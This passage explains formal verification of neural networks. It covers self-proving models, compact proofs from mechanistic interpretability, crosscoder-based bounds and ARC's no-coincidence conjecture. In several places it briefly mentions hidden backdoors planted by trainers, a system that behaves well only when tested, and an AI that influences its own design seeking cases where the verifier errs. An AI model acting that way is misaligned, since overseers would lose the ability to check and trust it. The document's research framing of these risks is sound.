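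Later programs can handle larger networks. Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems* puts the limit at about a million units in special cases. It is an unsigned and undated summary, so the figure is only a rough guide. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had about 4.7 million comparable units and used all of them for every token it read or wrote.

Size is only part of the problem. Nobody has a rule for honesty comparable to the rules used in this research. A typical one is that a small change to every pixel of a photograph won't change what the network identifies in it, and a proof of this kind covers photographs close to one particular photograph.

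Researchers can sometimes prove much more about a small part of a model. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) studies small trained components in three language models. These components answer yes-or-no questions by following chains of statements about people. Each of the 23 components that learned the task has a proof that it never answers yes when the correct answer is no. For questions about two different people, the proofs also guarantee a correct answer for a chain of any length, as long as no chain loops back on itself. Lean has checked nine of the proofs.

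Another component reached the right answer on all 3,000 random tests when the researchers let it run until it settled. But in normal use, the model reads the answer after a fixed number of steps, and this component was too slow for chains of four or more statements. The tests missed the fault, but the proof method rejected the component. The proofs assume that the component receives the right information from the rest of the model, which the researchers have measured but not proved.

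Knowledge of a network's inner workings may make longer proofs practical. However, cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide some behaviors in it so that no efficient inspection would find them.

### Models that prove each answer

If nobody can prove that a model is always right, it may still be able to prove each answer it gives. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model *self-proving* if it usually gives a correct answer and then convinces a verifier of it. More exactly, a model is β-self-proving if, for a question drawn at random from some stated distribution,

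the probability that the verifier accepts the model's answer is at least β.

The verifier is a fixed program that people have proved sound, so its guarantee holds for every question and every model. But β is only an average, so the model may fail to convince the verifier on an unusual question. The user then has no answer to rely on, but she is very unlikely to accept a wrong one. If the soundness error is s, the model must be right with probability at least β − s.

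The researchers tested this on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53. The model proves this by supplying two more numbers, 1 and −1, and the verifier confirms that

1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53

and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides both must also divide 212 − 159, so none can be larger than 53. A false claim always fails. If a model claimed that the answer for 48 and 18 was 3, the verifier would find that 3 divides both, but the model could not supply the two extra numbers. Whatever it multiplied 48 and 18 by, the sum would be a multiple of 6.

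The researchers trained small language models, with 6.3 million weights, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs. They compared several kinds of training:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8 per cent | None |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8 per cent | 60.3 per cent |
| The same examples, then rewards when the verifier accepts | 98.9 per cent | 78.3 per cent |
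| Examples that also show how to calculate the proof | 98.6 per cent | 96.0 per cent |

The model in the last row failed to prove 4 per cent of its answers. Since the verifier never accepts a wrong answer here, these include all the wrong ones, which were 1.4 per cent of the total. The other 2.6 per cent were right, but the user could not tell them from the wrong ones. The model in the first row got only 0.2 per cent of its answers wrong, but nothing in its output showed which ones.

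The training run with rewards took more than a month on one graphics chip, while a run with worked calculations took about 75 minutes. The worked examples showed only the first few steps of each calculation, but the models learned to prove some answers that needed more steps, which suggests that they had learned more than to copy what they were shown.

The task was easy, since an ordinary computer can find the greatest common divisor almost instantly by repeatedly taking remainders. The experiment shows that a model can learn to prove its answers, but it doesn't show that this works for questions people can't already answer. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each kind of question. *Neural Interactive Proofs* points out that the method relies on a hand-designed verifier, so it can't be used for questions where nobody knows how to write one.

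Where a verifier exists, the user has much less need to trust the system, because she can rely on an accepted answer even if the model is badly trained or hiding a backdoor. The verifier checks only the answer it is given, not how the model would respond to other questions, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle. The check also remains valid after the model is updated, because it doesn't depend on any proof about the model.

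A similar check can apply to actions. In the fish tank, a small program could sit between the AI system and the tap and refuse any amount above the cautious limit. If the tank starts with at most 100 liters and no permitted action can raise the volume above 100, the tank never overflows, however long the system runs. Checking each action is therefore enough to guarantee that nothing the system does through the tap causes an overflow, and nobody has to analyze the network. The guarantee holds only while the model of the tank is right and the system can't tamper with the program. It covers only the tap, just as the prepaid card limited only an agent's spending.

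## Does proving things about a neural network require understanding how it works?

The program that guards the fish tank's tap never looks inside the AI system's network. A proof about the network itself doesn't require understanding how it works either, if the network has few enough possible inputs, because a computer can run the network on every input and count the correct answers. When there are too many inputs to try, the proof needs a shortcut, and the shortcuts researchers have found so far come from knowing how the network works.

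### Testing every input

Suppose a network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. There are 64<sup>4</sup> = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. With twenty numbers, there are 64<sup>20</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>36</sup>, possible inputs. A computer that tried a billion billion inputs a second would need about 42 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe.

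A random sample of 10,000 inputs would give a good estimate of the network's average accuracy in either case. But the estimate applies only to inputs drawn in the same way, and an attacker could choose inputs that the sample missed.

### A network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used this task to test how much knowing how a network works could shorten a proof. They trained 151 small one-layer transformers, the kind of network behind LLMs, from different random starting points. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of all inputs.

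The researchers first worked out how the networks find the answer. A transformer gives each number in the input an amount of *attention*, which determines how strongly that number affects the output. In these networks, each number gets on average about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and the network copies the number that gets the most. If the input is 30, 30, 31 and 30, the three 30s together get 3 units of attention and the 31 gets 3.4, so the network outputs 31. The order of the numbers has little effect on the result.

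They then designed 102 ways to prove a minimum accuracy. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general theorem that a certain calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of this type. The second is a record of that calculation for a particular network. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and its tightness by dividing the guaranteed accuracy by the true accuracy.

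One of the proofs checks only inputs that contain at most three different numbers. In the input 12, 45, 50, 7, for example, 12 and 45 together can't push the network further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone, because attention combines the effects of the numbers as a weighted average. So if the network is right on every input that has 50 as its largest number, ends in 7 and contains at most one of 12 and 45, it must be right on this one too.

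| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.9 per cent | 1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3 per cent | 16,000 |
| Also find the worst case for parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2 per cent | 8,000 |
| The same, without keeping related quantities together | 2 million | 34.9 per cent | 8,000 |

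The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks, and the other figures are approximate. The last column is the researchers' measure of how little a proof explains. It counts the values that someone would still have to observe even if everything the proof assumes about the network's structure is correct. Testing every input assumes nothing about the structure, so it leaves a score to observe for each of 64 possible answers to each of 16.8 million inputs, about a billion values in all.

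The last two rows differ because finding worst cases separately can make the guarantee weaker than necessary. If a is between 0 and 10 and b is 10 − a, then a + b is always 10, but adding the lowest possible value of each gives 0. The researchers knew from the mechanism which influences hardly varied, so they could keep the important quantities together. This doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

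The savings grow with the size of the problem. For networks that find the largest of twenty numbers, testing every input would take about 2<sup>148</sup> operations, 2<sup>70</sup> times as many as training GPT-3 took. The second method in the table guaranteed 88.4 per cent accuracy in under two minutes.

### Evidence that short proofs need understanding

Across the 102 methods, shorter proofs generally left fewer values unexplained, partly because the researchers derived them from their own account of the mechanism. A comparison between networks is more informative. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. When applied to different networks, these proofs stayed the same length but gave tighter guarantees where the assumption was closer to the truth. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the accuracy of the assumption accounted for about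 41 per cent of the variation in tightness.

Gross and colleagues also failed to shorten the part of the proof about copying, partly, they say, because they didn't understand how the network's weights do the copying. This suggests that a gap in understanding makes a proof longer, but another team might have found a shortcut they missed.

All the short proofs guarantee less accuracy than the networks actually have. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs uncovered, while the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. Someone worried about a single dangerous input would learn little from such a guarantee unless the proof showed that it covered that input.

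### Small errors that add up

To shorten a proof, researchers replace part of a network with something simpler and put a limit on the difference. The difference may be tiny, but the next layer can magnify it. *Interactions between crosscoder features*, a 2026 paper that extends the method to language models, expresses this as a formula. If a layer can stretch any difference by a factor of at most K, and simplifying that layer adds a new error of at most d, then

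error after the layer ≤ K × (error before the layer) + d.

With K = 3 and d = 0.01, the limit after one layer is 0.01. After ten layers it is about 295, which is useless if the network's outputs are between 0 and 1.

The real error is usually much smaller, because errors partly cancel. If 10,000 errors of 0.01 each have random signs, their sum is typically about 1, but if they all have the same sign, it is 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it shows that the errors partly cancel. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in a one-layer network. The error was small when they simplified the product of several tables of weights as a whole, but when they simplified each table separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the limit was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the guarantee worthless.

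They suspect that there is often no short explanation a person could follow for why such errors don't build up. If so, some networks could work reliably even though nobody can give a short proof that they do.

### Larger networks

Later work has improved the explanations, but they are not yet good enough for a whole language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues examined small networks that learn operations like adding hours on a clock. In that study, a more detailed account of the mechanism gave a tighter guarantee from a proof of the same length.

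The 2026 paper tries to avoid writing a new proof by hand for every network. It uses a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers with one shared list of features. A general method for turning crosscoders into proofs would work on any model that has a crosscoder. The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories.

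The method keeps only the strongest feature at each of the model's internal units and counts the rest as error. At first, the strongest feature accounted for an average of 30 per cent of the total activity. Penalizing the crosscoder for spreading activity over several features raised this to 80 per cent, but made its descriptions of the model about 20 per cent less accurate. The resulting guarantees were informative for some single layers, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model. The model was thousands of times smaller than GPT-3, and the paper concludes that the procedure is "not yet practically applicable to large models".

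### A reason for every coincidence

Mathematicians often believe things they can't prove. Nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal digits of π, but if 3 made up 11 per cent of them, mathematicians would expect to find a reason. Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers calls this the no-coincidence principle: anything in mathematics that looks like an outrageous coincidence has an explanation.

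Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues. ARC hopes the principle also applies to neural networks. If a trained network's weights were random, its success would be an outrageous coincidence, so there should be a reason for it. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), ARC's Eric Neyman proposed a precise version of the principle for a simpler kind of system.

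A *reversible circuit* changes a row of bits step by step in a way that can be undone. Neyman's circuits have 3n bits. Each gate replaces three of the bits according to a fixed rule that never gives two different inputs the same output. A random circuit has n<sup>2</sup> layers of n gates, with the rules and the wiring chosen at random.

The rare property is that no input ending in n zeros leads to an output ending in n zeros. Suppose n = 10, so that the circuit has 30 bits. There are 2<sup>20</sup> inputs ending in ten zeros, or about a million. If the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the chance of finding none is roughly

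e<sup>−1024</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−445</sup>.

Some circuits do have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because it always turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, which is clear from its design.

The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is a polynomial-time verifier that reads a circuit together with a short piece of advice, and that:

- for every circuit with the property, some advice makes the verifier accept;
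- for 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice does.

For the circuit that flips every bit, the advice might be "each bit passes through one gate that reverses it". Advice is "short" if its length is at most polynomial in the size of the circuit.

Unlike a proof checker, the verifier is allowed to accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n in a way that doesn't depend on the first n. For each setting of the first n bits, there are 2<sup>n</sup> inputs ending in n zeros, and on average one of them gives an output ending in n zeros. The chance that none of them does is about 37 per cent. Because the scrambling is the same for every setting, the whole circuit also has about a 37 per cent chance of having the property. The verifier can't reject all circuits with this structure, because it must accept those that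 have the property, so it will also accept some that don't. The advice it receives is a *heuristic argument*, which makes a claim plausible without proving it.

If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99 per cent of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Most experts think that equality is false, so the conjecture has to allow the verifier some errors.

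### What the conjecture would settle

If the conjecture is true, every circuit with this very unlikely property has a short piece of evidence that a fast program can recognize. This would count against the idea that a system can behave in a surprising way for no reason that anyone could state. But the result would cover only one property of one kind of circuit, and it wouldn't provide a way to find the evidence. The Alignment Research Center also acknowledges that the program might accept evidence that doesn't describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense.

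If the conjecture is false, then any fast verifier that rejects nearly all random circuits will also fail to accept some circuits that have the property, whatever advice it gets. Those circuits would support Yampolskiy's claim that some decisions have no explanation better than incompressible strings do, because they would be examples of a system's surprising behavior rather than strings of bits. They might still be circuits that no training process would ever produce. Neyman writes that a refutation could lead ARC to lose faith that neural networks are explainable and to change its research, unless the refutation relied on an accident of the conjecture's wording.

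The conjecture still seems to be open and may stay that way. Neyman thinks that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. The evidence so far is slight. In an online comment, Neyman reports that when ARC experimented with small circuits that have the property, the reason was obvious from looking at them. Small circuits leave little room for a complicated reason, so this doesn't tell us much about large ones. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* presents a proof that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms. Under that assumption, refuting one of the stronger forms would also refute the weaker one. In personal notes titled *refuting NCP*, a skeptic predicts that the principle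 holds for many compressible systems for "dumb reasons" but fails in general.

### Estimates that don't rely on samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made more progress on using explanations to estimate how a network behaves on average. *Competing with sampling*, an ARC paper, gives the example of an alarm that goes off only when an AI system's output meets three conditions. If each condition holds once in a million cases, and the three are independent, the alarm goes off once in 10<sup>18</sup> cases. Running the system until the alarm goes off would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs, but measuring how often each condition holds separately takes about three million runs in total.

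The saving depends on the claim of independence. If the three conditions always occur together, the true rate is one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. ARC therefore wants the claim to come from the structure of the network and never from a pattern in samples. Suppose an estimator has a structural argument that a system's average output is 0, and a test then shows that the system outputs 1 on a hundred of its 2<sup>100</sup> possible inputs. The estimate should rise by only 100/2<sup>100</sup>, unless somebody points out a reason why the system should behave the same way on the other inputs. An estimator that extrapolated from samples would be wrong about a system that behaves well only when somebody is testing it, though refusing to extrapolate seems perverse for an ordinary program.

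In May 2026, researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is one of the simplest kinds of layered network. Their method estimates a network's average output from its weights, and is substantially more efficient than running the network on random inputs. But it works on networks with random weights, before training adds the structure that an explanation would have to describe. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a member of the team acknowledges that there isn't "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

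Christiano returned in 2026 to lead ARC. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes its program as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than producing the phenomenon, which he thinks is less than 50-50. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. So in his view, the main danger is that explanations exist but nobody finds them in time.

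### Who has to understand the network?

Gross and colleagues had to understand their networks to write short proofs, but other people can rely on the proofs without that understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of how it works, and returns a guaranteed level of performance. The explanation can come from anyone, because the general theorem covers every network of the right type, so a wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but never makes it false. For example, if a dishonest prover claimed that the network looks for the smallest number, the guaranteed level would be close to zero.

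The researchers counted operations in a way that reflects this division of labor. Some of their proofs break a table of weights into a few simple patterns, and the count includes confirming that the breakdown is valid but not finding it. A superhuman AI could find the breakdown and a computer could do the rest, but people would still need to check the general theorem once, or have a proof checker do it. They would also have to account for rounding, which Gross and colleagues left for later, because the theorem is about exact numbers and the networks use rounded ones.

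A short proof can also teach its reader something about the network. One of the proofs replaced part of each network with an average that ignores the last number in the input, and the guarantee hardly changed. A reader can infer that the last number has little effect through that part of the network, but doesn't need to infer this to use the guarantee.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) goes further and doesn't expect people to understand the explanations. An algorithm will read them, so ARC allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person. ARC therefore accepts much of what Yampolskiy says about incomprehensibility, but is betting that he is wrong about unexplainability. Its plan gives less protection against a dishonest prover than a proof does. A verifier that accepts heuristic arguments can accept a false claim, and the limit of 1 per cent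 applies to random circuits. An AI system that could influence its own design might look for a case where the verifier is wrong.

Whoever or whatever supplies the explanation may also need to have watched the network being trained. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from the code beyond what the program does. A short explanation of the original program would still exist, but only somebody who had seen that program could supply it. The Alignment Research Center worries that a network's weights could be scrambled in the same way, and plans to record each piece of structure as training creates it. It hopes this would take no longer than training, which would roughly double the cost of building the system. Developers would have to start recording before they knew whether they would need the explanation, because it might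 be impossible to recover from the finished weights.
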